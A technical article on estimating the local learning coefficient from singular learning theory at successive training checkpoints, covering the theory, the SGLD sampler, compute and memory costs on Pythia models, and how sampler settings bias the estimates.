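# The compute cost of estimating local learning coefficients across training checkpoints

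## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) measures how tightly a neural network's loss constrains its parameters around a particular setting. It comes from singular learning theory, the part of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Researchers estimate the coefficient at successive checkpoints of a training run and interpret changes in the resulting curve as signs that the network's internal structure is changing.

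A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers, from a few thousand to many billions, that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. The loss measures how bad those predictions are. For a language model, it is the average, over a body of text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or word fragment) that came next. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss, and a checkpoint, written w*, is a copy of all the parameters at one step. The population loss L(w) averages over everything the data source could produce, and nobody can compute it exactly for real data. The empirical loss Lₙ(w) averages over the n examples in hand. The local learning coefficient λ is defined by the population loss, but estimates of it have to use the empirical loss.

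Some changes to a checkpoint's parameters w* raise the loss immediately, while others leave it unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function the same. The LLC measures how much freedom there is near w* to change the parameters without raising the loss.

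### The volume law

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by a volume. Suppose that w* is a local minimum of L, and take a small ball around it in which no setting has a lower loss than w* itself. Pick a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of those settings in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

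V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

with a constant c, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m, the multiplicity, which is at least 1. The exponent λ is the LLC. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume shrinks as a plain power of the tolerance. (The literature also uses ε for the step size of the sampler that estimates λ, which is an unrelated quantity.)

A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so plenty of nearly-as-good settings remain even at a strict tolerance. Specifying where the good region lies inside the ball takes more bits the smaller the region is, and each halving of an already small tolerance adds about λ bits. This is why Lau and colleagues treat λ as a measure of complexity.

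### Three small cases

The loss u² + v², with two parameters u and v, is shaped like a round bowl. The parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1, so λ = 1.

The loss (u + v)² is zero everywhere on the line u + v = 0. The settings with loss at most ε form a strip of width √(2ε) along that line. Inside a ball of radius r, the strip has an area of about 2r√(2ε), which is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

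The last case has one parameter, u, and the loss u⁴. The loss is within ε of its minimum when u is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the volume of settings within ε falls to 1/10,000 of its previous value for the bowl, 1/100 for the valley, and 1/10 for the quartic.

One could try to estimate the LLC without measuring volumes by taking half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves to second order. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) motivates the LLC similarly, as a count of the parameters that matter after removing the free directions.

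| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Volume within ε | λ | Half the Hessian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 | πε | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | about 2r√(2ε) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| constant | 1 | 2r | 0 | 0 |

The count works for the bowl and the valley but fails for u⁴, whose second derivative, 12u², is zero at the minimum. The Hessian there is the same as for an unused parameter, although the loss rises when u moves. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states that when a loss is a sum of such terms, a quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, a quartic direction adds 1/4, and an unused one adds nothing. The paper also gives the example of u⁴ + v⁴, with λ = 1/2, and u²v⁴, with λ = 1/4, which no Hessian statistic can distinguish at the origin.

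Such losses do arise in networks. A linear network with two layers of one weight each, a and b, multiplies its input by ab. If the right answer is always zero, its loss is proportional to a²b². Levine (2026) works through this example in *Math for AI Safety*. The loss is at its minimum everywhere on both axes, and the region where the loss is below ε is a thin cross with area of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε). Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so the logarithm in the volume law appears.

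The simple count is also right in some less trivial networks. In the toy model of *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a small network with 18 parameters compresses six features into two dimensions, and the features form the corners of a polygon. The hexagon's only free movement is rotation, which leaves 17 constrained directions and λ = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free parameters, and its λ is 7.

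The LLC measures only the exponent. Making the bowl steeper, say 100u² + 100v², changes the constant c but leaves λ at 1, which is why Hoogland and colleagues warn against picturing the LLC as the broadness of a basin. Lau and colleagues prove that λ also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Such a change stretches volumes near w* by a factor that lies between two positive constants, so it can change c but not λ. Hessian-based measures of flatness lack this property, since the ReLU rescaling above changes them without changing the function.

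λ does depend on the model and the data, however, and one should not take it for the difficulty of the task as such. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter w that mixes a simple function f₁ and a random lookup table f₂ as w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. The simple function gets λ = 1/2 and the lookup table gets 1/16, only because w enters through its eighth power. They think real networks may behave less arbitrarily than this, but they leave that as a conjecture.

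### Where the idea comes from

Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001 and explained the theory behind it in a 2009 book. He was studying Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all parameter settings, whereas ordinary training picks one. Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which weights the settings before any data arrive. After n examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each setting w by the probability that w assigns to the data, exp(−n·Lₙ(w)). Scaling the new weights to add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

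The volume law enters as follows. Settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by much more than 1/n keep almost no weight. The total weight near w* is therefore roughly exp(−n·Lₙ(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), and that volume shrinks like n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of the total is then

n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n

plus smaller terms. Statisticians call this quantity the free energy of the region, and a region with a lower free energy holds more of the posterior. In classical statistics, where every minimum is a proper bowl, the coefficient of log n is d/2 for a model with d parameters. Watanabe proved that λ takes its place when the model is singular, meaning that different settings can give the same predictions or that the Fisher information, the matrix that says how fast the predictions change in each parameter direction, vanishes in some direction. Neural networks are singular, and λ is at most d/2,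 often far less. Levine's exposition adds a second half to the theorem: the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data falls as λ/n, so the same number governs generalization.

The formula implies a tradeoff between fit and simplicity. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a λ 10 lower. It holds more of the posterior as long as 0.01·n is less than 10·log n, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, the more accurate but more complex region quickly comes to hold most of the posterior. A Bayesian learner can therefore move through a series of distinct phases as it sees more data.

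It is an open question, as Levine says, whether gradient descent does anything similar, because Watanabe's theorem is about posteriors and training a network is not Bayesian inference.

Watanabe's original coefficient describes a model as a whole, at the lowest loss it can reach. This is of little use for a trained network because, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes, one rarely has access to a global minimum. Lau and colleagues (preprint 2023, published at AISTATS 2025) restricted the definition to a ball around one local minimum, so that the coefficient describes a particular set of trained weights.

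λ can be computed exactly for very few networks. The general method is to find coordinates in which the rise in loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on, times a factor that is never zero. If the change of coordinates stretches volume by a product of powers u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) and so on, then λ is the smallest of the fractions (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The loss u⁴ already has this form with k = 2 and h = 0, so λ = 1/4. For the bowl u² + v², substituting v = ut turns the loss into u²(1 + t²) and stretches area by u, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 1.

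Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist. Finding them for a given network requires an exact formula for the population loss, which no one has for natural text. Lau and colleagues list only a handful of model families for which mathematicians have found them. The most realistic is the deep linear network, a stack of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Miki Aoyagi solved this case in 2024.

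For everything else, researchers use an estimate, λ̂. They sample parameter values near the checkpoint with a noisy form of gradient descent and measure how much the loss rises on average. The definition requires w* to be a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually is not one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and report that estimates are stable throughout training if the sampler stays close enough to the checkpoint. They call the explanation for this stability an open problem.

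### Why researchers measure it over training

A single λ̂ value for one network is not very informative, because there is usually no true value to compare it with. Lau and colleagues find such estimates useful mainly for comparing related models, and checkpoints from the same training run are very closely related.

Hoogland and colleagues traced λ̂ through the training of a small two-layer transformer language model with about 3 million parameters, and divided the run into stages at the points where the curve levelled off. The estimate rose by 26.4 in the first stage, while the model learned which token tends to follow which, and by 22.5 in the second, while it learned common short phrases. In the third stage the estimate fell by 1.57 and the loss improved by only 0.18, while some attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) began to attend to the previous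 token. This is the first half of the induction circuit, a mechanism that lets a transformer continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. The second half formed in the fourth stage, as the estimate rose again. Four of the five stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds.

Their second model gives a stronger reason to track more than the loss. It was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, trained to infer a linear function from examples in its input. Between training steps 40,000 and 320,000, its loss fell by only about 0.12, compared with 2.21 in the previous stage, while λ̂ fell by more than 56. Over the same steps, the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many of the weights in its normalization layers moved toward zero. Hessian statistics detected only one of the four stage boundaries in this run. *Dynamics of Transient Structure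 in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also tracks the estimate over training in models of this type and finds that λ̂ falls during some stages.

The LLC is appealing because it can detect changes that no one has thought to test for, whereas a test for induction heads detects only induction heads. A bend in the LLC curve can indicate that something changed, but researchers still have to find out what.

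The evidence, which Hoogland and colleagues call suggestive, is that changes in the curve coincide with the listed developments. The positions of the boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and on how heavily one smooths the curve. It is also unclear what the height of the curve means. The five changes in the language model's estimate add up to about 58, while d/2 for that network is about 1.5 million. Either almost every direction in the network is degenerate or λ̂ is well below λ, and one cannot tell which from the curve alone.

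A curve of this kind needs a fresh sampling run at every checkpoint, and each step of each run needs a forward and backward pass through the whole network. The first question is how much compute a full curve takes. The second is how far that amount depends on the sampler's settings, the size of the model and the number of checkpoints. The third is whether the estimates can be trusted in large models. This is the hardest question because no exact value exists to check them against at a billion parameters and above, and the results published in 2025 and 2026 conflict.

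## How one estimate is computed and what it costs

To get the estimate λ̂, one multiplies the average rise in loss near the checkpoint by a constant:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

where E[Lₙ(w)] is the average loss over the parameter settings that the sampler visits and n is, as before, the number of examples. The factor β is the inverse temperature. It enters only through the product nβ, which sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. Most of the compute usually goes into the average.

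### Why an average loss reveals an exponent

The sampler should visit each setting w with a frequency proportional to exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w)). The larger nβ is, the more time the sampler spends at settings with low loss.

Now sort the nearby settings by their excess loss, x = L(w) − L(w*). Under the volume law, the volume of settings with an excess below x grows like x^λ, so a thin shell of settings around x has a volume proportional to x^(λ−1). (This leaves aside the logarithm in the law, which matters less as nβ grows.) The sampler visits the shell in proportion to its volume times exp(−nβx). The average excess is therefore

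E[x] = ∫ x^λ e^(−nβx) dx ÷ ∫ x^(λ−1) e^(−nβx) dx = λ/(nβ)

and multiplying by nβ leaves λ. When λ is high, most of the volume below any given loss lies close to that loss, so the sampler spends its time higher up. The constant c of the volume law cancels. With nβ = 100, the average rise is 0.01 for the bowl u² + v², 0.005 for the valley (u + v)² and 0.0025 for u⁴. Multiplying by 100 recovers their coefficients of 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

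However, the sampler has to use the empirical loss Lₙ, which differs from L by random errors that depend on which examples are in the data. At β = 1 the sampler stays so near the minimum that these errors remain a fixed fraction of the rise in loss, however large n gets. Watanabe showed in 2013 that β = 1/log n (the natural logarithm) solves this problem. The sampler then reaches losses about log n times further above the minimum, where the rise in loss outgrows the errors as n increases. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes the resulting estimate as asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average error vanishes as n grows. The random error shrinks slowly, though. In Lau and colleagues' expansion, it is a random factor times √(λ/(2 log n)), and the square root is about 1.3 for λ = 50 and a million examples.

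With a million examples, Watanabe's choice makes nβ about 72,400, and a network with λ = 50 should show an average rise in loss of 0.0007. Researchers often set nβ much lower by hand instead. The example code in *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), a Python library for this kind of work created by the research organisation Timaeus, sets nβ to 30. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) used 1.77 for a sweep over the checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. At nβ = 30, the same λ of 50 would give a rise of about 1.7, so the choice of nβ determines how far from the minimum one measures.

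A sampler without a boundary could also drift out of the small ball around w* and end up at a different solution. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a pull towards w*, so that the target frequency becomes proportional to

exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

where γ is the strength of the localization. They show that the average loss under this distribution matches the free energy of the softened neighbourhood to leading order. That the coefficient in this free energy equals λ is still a conjecture, and they leave the exact conditions on γ to future work.

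### The sampler, line by line

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws from this distribution with the ordinary machinery of training. One chain of Lau and colleagues' procedure runs as follows.

1. Load w* into the working parameters w, and keep a second copy of w* as an anchor.
2. Take a minibatch, a small random group of examples from the data.
3. Run the network forward on the minibatch and record its average loss, L_B(w).
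4. Run backward to get the gradient ∇L_B(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
5. Replace w by w − (ε/2)·[nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε·ξ, where ε is the step size and ξ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution for every parameter.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Drop the losses from the opening steps (the burn-in), average the rest over all draws and all chains, subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by nβ.

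The gradient term in line 5 moves the parameters toward lower loss. The noise tends to push the loss back up, because random moves away from a minimum lead uphill or along flat directions. Once the two balance, the recorded loss stops rising and the parameters approximately follow the target distribution. The original SGLD of Welling and Teh (2011) changed the step size on a schedule, but the optimizer in Timaeus' `devinterp.optim` package omits the schedule, as Lau and colleagues do.

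The backward pass already requires a forward pass, so in line 3 Lau and colleagues reuse that pass's loss as an unbiased estimate of Lₙ(w). The measurement therefore adds almost no compute to the move.

The larger saving in compute comes from using minibatches. Exact samplers compute the gradient on the whole dataset at every step. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with one of them, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which also rejects some proposed moves to correct numerical errors. They tested a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, with SGLD using 32 examples per step. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. At 100,000 examples, a full-gradient step processes 3,125 times as many examples as an SGLD step (100,000 / 32). However, SGLD does not guarantee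 unbiased sampling.

Some versions also precondition the step, giving each direction its own step size. Furman and Lau write this as a matrix A that multiplies both the drift and the variance of the noise. A full matrix for a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries, so large models need something like RMSProp, which keeps one running average of squared gradients per parameter. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers on deep linear networks, favours SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning. The extra arithmetic is trivial, but the running averages take up memory.

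Burn-in, the early part of the chain that is discarded, is often the largest part. A chain starts at w*, where the loss is usually close to its local minimum, so the early losses are too low and including them pulls the estimate down. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of every chain in their experiments on deep linear networks and ResNet18, an image classifier.

Runs keep so few draws because a large network may not need many. Under the volume law, nβ times the excess loss at one random draw has mean λ and standard deviation √λ. If λ is 50, one draw is off by about 7, and the average of 60 independent draws by about 0.9. If λ is 10,000, a single draw is accurate to 1%. Real chains need more draws than this because successive SGLD draws are far from independent and minibatches add noise. Still, much of a long chain's compute goes into reaching the right loss level, and comparatively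 little into averaging after that.

### Counting the operations

The usual rule for the cost of a network pass counts floating-point operations (FLOP). In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass does about twice as much work, because it computes one gradient for the weights and another to hand down to the layer below. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so an estimate costs

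sampling FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens per step × steps per chain × chains

where the steps include burn-in and any steps skipped between draws. The rule leaves out the comparisons between positions inside the attention layers. For a billion-parameter model of the kind discussed below, these add roughly 1% when each string has 128 tokens and up to 13% at 2,048 tokens. Generating the noise and updating the parameters takes perhaps a few dozen operations per parameter per step, which is negligible next to the 6,144 that a minibatch of 1,024 tokens requires.

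Changing nβ, γ or ε affects the total compute only by changing how many steps the chain needs, since the compute per step stays the same.

The remaining item is Lₙ(w*), the loss at the checkpoint. Computing it takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but the formula multiplies any error in it by nβ. According to Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*, version 1 of the library averaged this loss by default over only as many minibatches as there were chains. If minibatch losses have a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, averaging four of them leaves an error of about 0.025, which shifts λ̂ by 0.75 at nβ = 30 and by about 1,800 at nβ = 72,400. Longer chains do not reduce this error, because every draw is compared with the same estimate of Lₙ(w*).

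Lau and colleagues' pseudocode avoids this by evaluating w* on the whole dataset. That takes little compute for a small dataset, but running ten million tokens through a billion-parameter model takes 2×10¹⁶ FLOP, which can exceed the compute used for sampling. Evaluating w* on the same minibatches that the chain uses would take less compute and cancel most of the scatter. If all chains share their minibatches, this adds one forward pass per step in total.

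Chains can run in parallel because they are independent. The steps within a chain have to run in order, since each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. More hardware can shorten a single step by splitting its minibatch, but a chain of 50,000 steps must still run them one at a time.

Running many short chains in parallel instead of one long chain takes less time but more compute, because each chain needs its own burn-in. With a burn-in of 150 steps, one chain needs 390 steps to produce 240 draws. Four parallel chains of 60 draws each finish in the time of 210 steps but use 840 steps in total. The extra chains do provide a check, since disagreement between them is a sign that the sampler has not settled.

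### A worked example on Pythia-1B

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers released 154 checkpoints from each training run. Ji and colleagues estimated the coefficient at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They used 128 synthetic strings of nested brackets, each 128 tokens long, and computed the loss only at positions where the next token was a closing bracket. For the full model, they ran two chains without preconditioning. Each chain took 150 burn-in steps and then 60 draws, with 8 strings per minibatch.

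Sampling processes 2 × 210 × 8 × 128 = 430,080 tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes about 2.6×10¹⁵ FLOP for a model with a billion parameters. Assuming a processor sustains 10¹³ FLOP per second, a plausible rate in 32-bit arithmetic, sampling would take a little over four minutes. Evaluating w* on all 128 strings adds about 3×10¹³ FLOP, or about 1%.

The 128 strings make 16 minibatches, so each chain goes through the same text about 13 times in 210 steps. Both chains used the minibatches in the same order and differed only in their noise, so agreement between them is weak evidence about how the choice of data affects the estimate. The published statistic averages all 210 steps, including burn-in. Ji and colleagues describe it as a finite-horizon sampling response, which is a weaker claim than calling it a converged estimate of λ.

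Published chains for other networks are far longer. For deep linear networks of around 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran chains of 50,000 steps, with 500 examples per step. Counting each example as one token, one chain takes about 1.5×10¹⁶ FLOP, almost six times as much as the Pythia-1B estimate, even though the network is a tenth of the size. Their ResNet18 chains had 2,000 to 3,000 steps, with 2,048 images per step.

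The table applies these chain lengths to Pythia-1B, with minibatches of 8 strings at the model's full context of 2,048 tokens. All its figures are calculated, and only the top row describes an actual run on this model. The row for the library's example assumes one step per draw and no burn-in.

| Source of the chain length | Chains | Steps per chain | Tokens per step | Total tokens | FLOP | Time at 10¹³ FLOP/s |
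|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, as run | 2 | 210 | 1,024 | 430,000 | 2.6×10¹⁵ | 4 minutes |
| *DevInterp* example | 4 | 200 | 16,384 | 13 million | 7.9×10¹⁶ | 2.2 hours |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 1 | 3,000 | 16,384 | 49 million | 2.9×10¹⁷ | 8 hours |
| Lau and colleagues, linear networks | 1 | 50,000 | 16,384 | 819 million | 4.9×10¹⁸ | 5.7 days |

Each row is one estimate at one checkpoint of the same model, but the largest takes about 1,900 times as much compute as the smallest. The longer strings account for a factor of 16, and the number of steps accounts for the rest. Describing an LLC estimate as light or heavy on compute therefore means little without the chain length and the tokens per step.

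### How model size enters

Compute per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so at the same settings an estimate for Pythia-6.9B takes 6.9 times as much compute as one for Pythia-1B.

The sampler settings may have to change with model size, however. Lau and colleagues retuned them for each size of linear network, because sampling tended to become unstable in larger networks unless the step size was smaller, and smaller steps required longer chains. For networks of about 100 million parameters, they used a step size 25 times smaller and five times as many steps as for networks of about a thousand parameters. If transformers behave similarly, the total compute grows faster than the parameter count.

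Memory is a separate limit. The sampler has to hold the weights, the anchor copy of w* and the gradients. At 4 bytes per 32-bit number, that takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 16 with RMSProp preconditioning. The next table gives the calculated memory totals and the compute for one estimate at Ji and colleagues' chain length.

| Model | Memory without preconditioner | Memory with preconditioner | FLOP per estimate |
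|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.8 GB | 1.1 GB | 1.8×10¹⁴ |
| Pythia-1B | 12 GB | 16 GB | 2.6×10¹⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 83 GB | 110 GB | 1.8×10¹⁶ |

Activations, the intermediate values that the backward pass needs, take additional memory that grows with the number of tokens per step. Pythia-1B's final layer alone produces a score for each of 50,304 possible tokens at every position, and these scores take 0.2 GB for Ji and colleagues' minibatches and 3.3 GB for 8 strings of 2,048 tokens. Processing a minibatch in pieces and adding up the gradients reduces activation memory and leaves the result the same apart from rounding. Chains that run on separate processors each need the full amount in the table.

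A 6.9-billion-parameter model thus needs more than the 80 GB of memory on a common data-centre GPU (graphics processor), even without a preconditioner. The estimate requires several GPUs, a GPU with more memory, or numbers stored in fewer bits.

Using fewer bits per number poses a risk specific to this method because the sampler relies on very small changes to the weights. At the step size Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks, 2×10⁻⁸, the noise in one step has a standard deviation of about 0.00014. Near 0.02, a typical size for a language model weight, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent values about 0.00012 apart. A typical random move is therefore about as large as the gap between neighboring values, and rounding can erase a smaller gradient term if the program adds it separately. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap is about 2×10⁻⁹.

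The usual compromise in training is to store the weights in 32 bits and run the forward and backward passes in 16. For the sampler, this saves time but little memory. The 32-bit weights, anchor and preconditioner take 12 bytes per parameter, and the 16-bit working copy and gradients add 4, so the total is 16 bytes, the same as with 32-bit arithmetic throughout. Ji and colleagues ran their SGLD chains entirely in 32-bit arithmetic.

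### What the devinterp library provides

Version 2.0 of *DevInterp* runs the whole procedure in one function call. The user supplies a language model, a dataset of equal-length strings, a step size, nβ, and the number of chains and draws. The function returns the average estimate, the estimate for each chain, and the loss at every step, so the user can check whether the chains agree and whether the loss had stopped rising. The library counts steps as draws times the steps between draws, plus burn-in, and this total goes in the cost formula. Its quickstart example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters.

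The library also stores the loss on every token at every draw, so several analyses can use the same sampling run. These losses take up only about 50 MB for four chains of 200 draws with 16,384 tokens each. A user can also request the loss on extra datasets, which requires more forward passes per draw. However, sampling over only part of the network, such as a single attention head, requires a new run for each part.

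The memory count above is consistent with the documentation. The version 1 optimizer pulls the weights towards their initial values, so it must store a copy of those values. It also had options, off by default, to save the noise and the quantities needed for an acceptance-rate diagnostic. Saving the noise would take another 4 bytes per parameter.

The version 2.0 README offers no guidance for models too large for one GPU. It lists no option for splitting a model or distributing chains over several GPUs, no precision setting and no memory requirements. Version 1 had partial support. Timaeus' *devinterp package* lists a data-loading helper with arguments for an accelerator object and for DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many GPUs. That helper only prepares inputs, which is a small part of distributed sampling.

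Users can run chains on several GPUs without special support by starting one process per GPU, each with a different random seed, and averaging the results. Splitting one chain's model across GPUs is harder. The library accepts any model that takes token IDs and returns scores, so a user could load one that is already split or in 16-bit precision, but would have to verify that the noise and the pull towards w* still work correctly on every piece.

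## How the sampler's settings change the estimate

Different sampler settings can give very different LLC estimates for the same checkpoint, even if no one makes a mistake. One can calculate the difference exactly when the loss is quadratic, and most of the behavior in that case carries over to real networks.

Suppose that moving a distance u from w* along direction i raises the loss by ½μᵢu². The number μᵢ is the curvature in that direction, and it is zero if the direction is flat. The sampler's target distribution is then a bell curve in every direction, with variance 1/(nβμᵢ + γ), because the loss and the pull towards w* both hold the parameters in place. The average rise in loss along direction i is ½μᵢ times this variance. Adding up the directions and multiplying by nβ gives the formula that Ji and colleagues derive in their appendix:

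λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

Every curved direction adds ½ to the true λ. In the estimate, a direction with curvature μᵢ adds ½ times a fraction that is close to 1 when nβμᵢ is much larger than γ, one half when the two are equal, and close to 0 when nβμᵢ is much smaller. The ratio γ/(nβ) therefore acts as a soft cut-off on curvature. The estimate includes most of the contribution of directions well above the cut-off and little of the contribution of those well below it. Raising nβ or reducing γ lowers the cut-off.

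In a hypothetical network with 10,000 parameters, the loss has curvature 1 along 1,000 directions and 0.001 along another 1,000, and it is flat along the remaining 8,000. The true λ is 1,000, half the number of curved directions.

| nβ | γ | Cut-off γ/nβ | From the steep directions | From the shallow directions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 455 | 5 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 500 | 250 | 750 |
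| 100,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 500 | 495 | 995 |

The first setting misses the shallow directions almost completely, the second includes half of their contribution, and the third includes nearly all of it.

Only the ratio of γ to nβ matters in this formula, so nβ = 1,000 with γ = 0.01 would also give 995. However, the two settings differ in how far the sampler travels. In a flat direction, only the pull holds the parameters, and they spread out with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 1 for γ = 1 and 10 for γ = 0.01. Both values are far larger than a typical weight of about 0.02 and would move a language model far outside the region where a quadratic describes its loss. Keeping the standard deviation down to 0.02 requires γ = 2,500, and nβ must then be 2.5 million to keep the cut-off at 0.001.

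Real networks also lack the clean gap between 1 and 0.001. Ji and colleagues computed the spread of curvatures for each attention head and feed-forward layer of Pythia-1B. Each tenfold increase in nβ/γ between 10⁴ and 10⁶, in their units, made the quadratic estimate about four times larger, and the estimate was still rising at 10⁸. With such a spectrum, the estimate does not level off at any setting, so one cannot read off λ.

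Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, take a more positive view of this dependence. They break down the statistics of which tokens follow which into patterns ranked by strength. Under assumptions about how the model's gradients respond to weak patterns, they prove that LLC estimates barely depend on patterns below some threshold. On their account, raising nβ makes the estimate sensitive to weaker patterns. An estimate at a low nβ describes the loss for a simplified version of the data, and may describe it well. A curve measured at one nβ is therefore meaningful, but curves measured at different values of nβ describe different things.

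The quadratic formula is too optimistic about minima that are not bowls. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the ideal estimate for the loss u²v², whose λ is ½, with the pull centred on the minimum. For large nβ it is approximately

½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58)

At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, the estimate is 0.43. It depends on nβ only through a logarithm, so raising it to 0.49 at the same γ would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹. No sampler can run at that value, so some bias at a singular minimum is unavoidable.

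### Why a lower bias takes a longer chain

Each step of the sampler multiplies the displacement in direction i by 1 − ε(nβμᵢ + γ)/2 and then adds noise. If ε(nβμᵢ + γ) is greater than 4, the step overshoots w* and lands farther away than it started, so the chain diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network.

The shallowest curved direction determines how long the chain has to run at that step size. Its contribution to the loss approaches the final value over roughly 1/(ε(nβμ_min + γ)) steps. With ε as large as the steepest direction allows, the number of steps needed grows like

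(nβμ_max + γ) / (nβμ_min + γ)

which is about 11, 500 and 990 for the three settings in the table. The flat directions do not come into it, because however slowly the chain spreads along them, the loss stays the same.

With ε at a tenth of the value at which the chain diverges, these ratios mean that the shallow directions reach 95% of their final contribution after about 80, 3,750 and 7,400 steps. The most biased setting therefore produces the best-looking chain. It settles within about 80 steps, and single draws from separate chains scatter by only about 20 around 460. A user could not tell from the output that this estimate is less than half of λ. Agreement between chains can show that the sampler has reached its target distribution, but not that the chosen γ and nβ make that distribution the right one for estimating λ.

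Ji and colleagues ran into the same limit in Pythia-1B when they sampled seven components at six checkpoints, with inverse temperatures from 100 to a million. They used exact gradients and a correction for step-size errors, and ran four chains of 1,024 warm-up steps and 1,024 draws for each target. Every setting had two targets, the real loss and its quadratic approximation, and both passed the convergence check in 405 of 630 settings. Many of the failures were at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above, where the steepest directions forced small steps and the other directions moved slowly. (The rest were mostly feed-forward layers with the loosest localization.)

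Preconditioning, with its separate step sizes, is an attempt to shrink this ratio.

The step size also biases the estimate well before the chain diverges. Discrete steps make the chain spread too widely, and the contribution of direction i grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ε(nβμᵢ + γ)/4)

When the step size is a tenth of the value at which sampling diverges, this adds 11% to the contributions of the steepest directions and almost nothing to those of the shallow ones. The three estimates become about 510, 805 and 1,050, and the last is now above the true λ. Cai checked the effect on the loss u², whose λ is ½. The formula predicts estimates of 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that size, and sampling gave 0.528 and 0.555.

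Cai then varied the step size over a factor of 10,000 on u²v², using chains of 100,000 steps that started at, and stayed anchored to, a point slightly away from the minimum. A perfect sampler would have returned 0.43. The smallest steps gave 3.3 because the chain was still coming down from its starting point. Steps ten times larger gave 0.30, with a spread of 0.25 between runs. The step size with the smallest spread, 0.04, gave 0.40, and the largest step size gave 0.57. Smaller steps need correspondingly longer chains, and at a fixed compute budget they can cause a larger error than big steps.

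### Stopping early

Stopping a chain too soon lowers the estimate because the shallow directions have not yet reached their final contribution to the loss. Including the burn-in lowers it for the same reason. Ji and colleagues give the exact correction for the quadratic case. After s steps, direction i has reached a fraction 1 − a^(2s) of its final contribution, where a is the multiplier 1 − ε(nβμᵢ + γ)/2.

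Running the middle setting of the example for 210 steps, the length of the full-model chains on Pythia-1B, would give an estimate of about 570 when averaged over all the steps. Dropping the first 150 steps raises it only to about 590, while a settled chain would give 805. This error would be hard to see in the loss curve. Over the last 60 steps the estimate climbs by about 10 while single draws scatter by about 25, so the curve looks flat even though the estimate is still more than 200 below the settled value.

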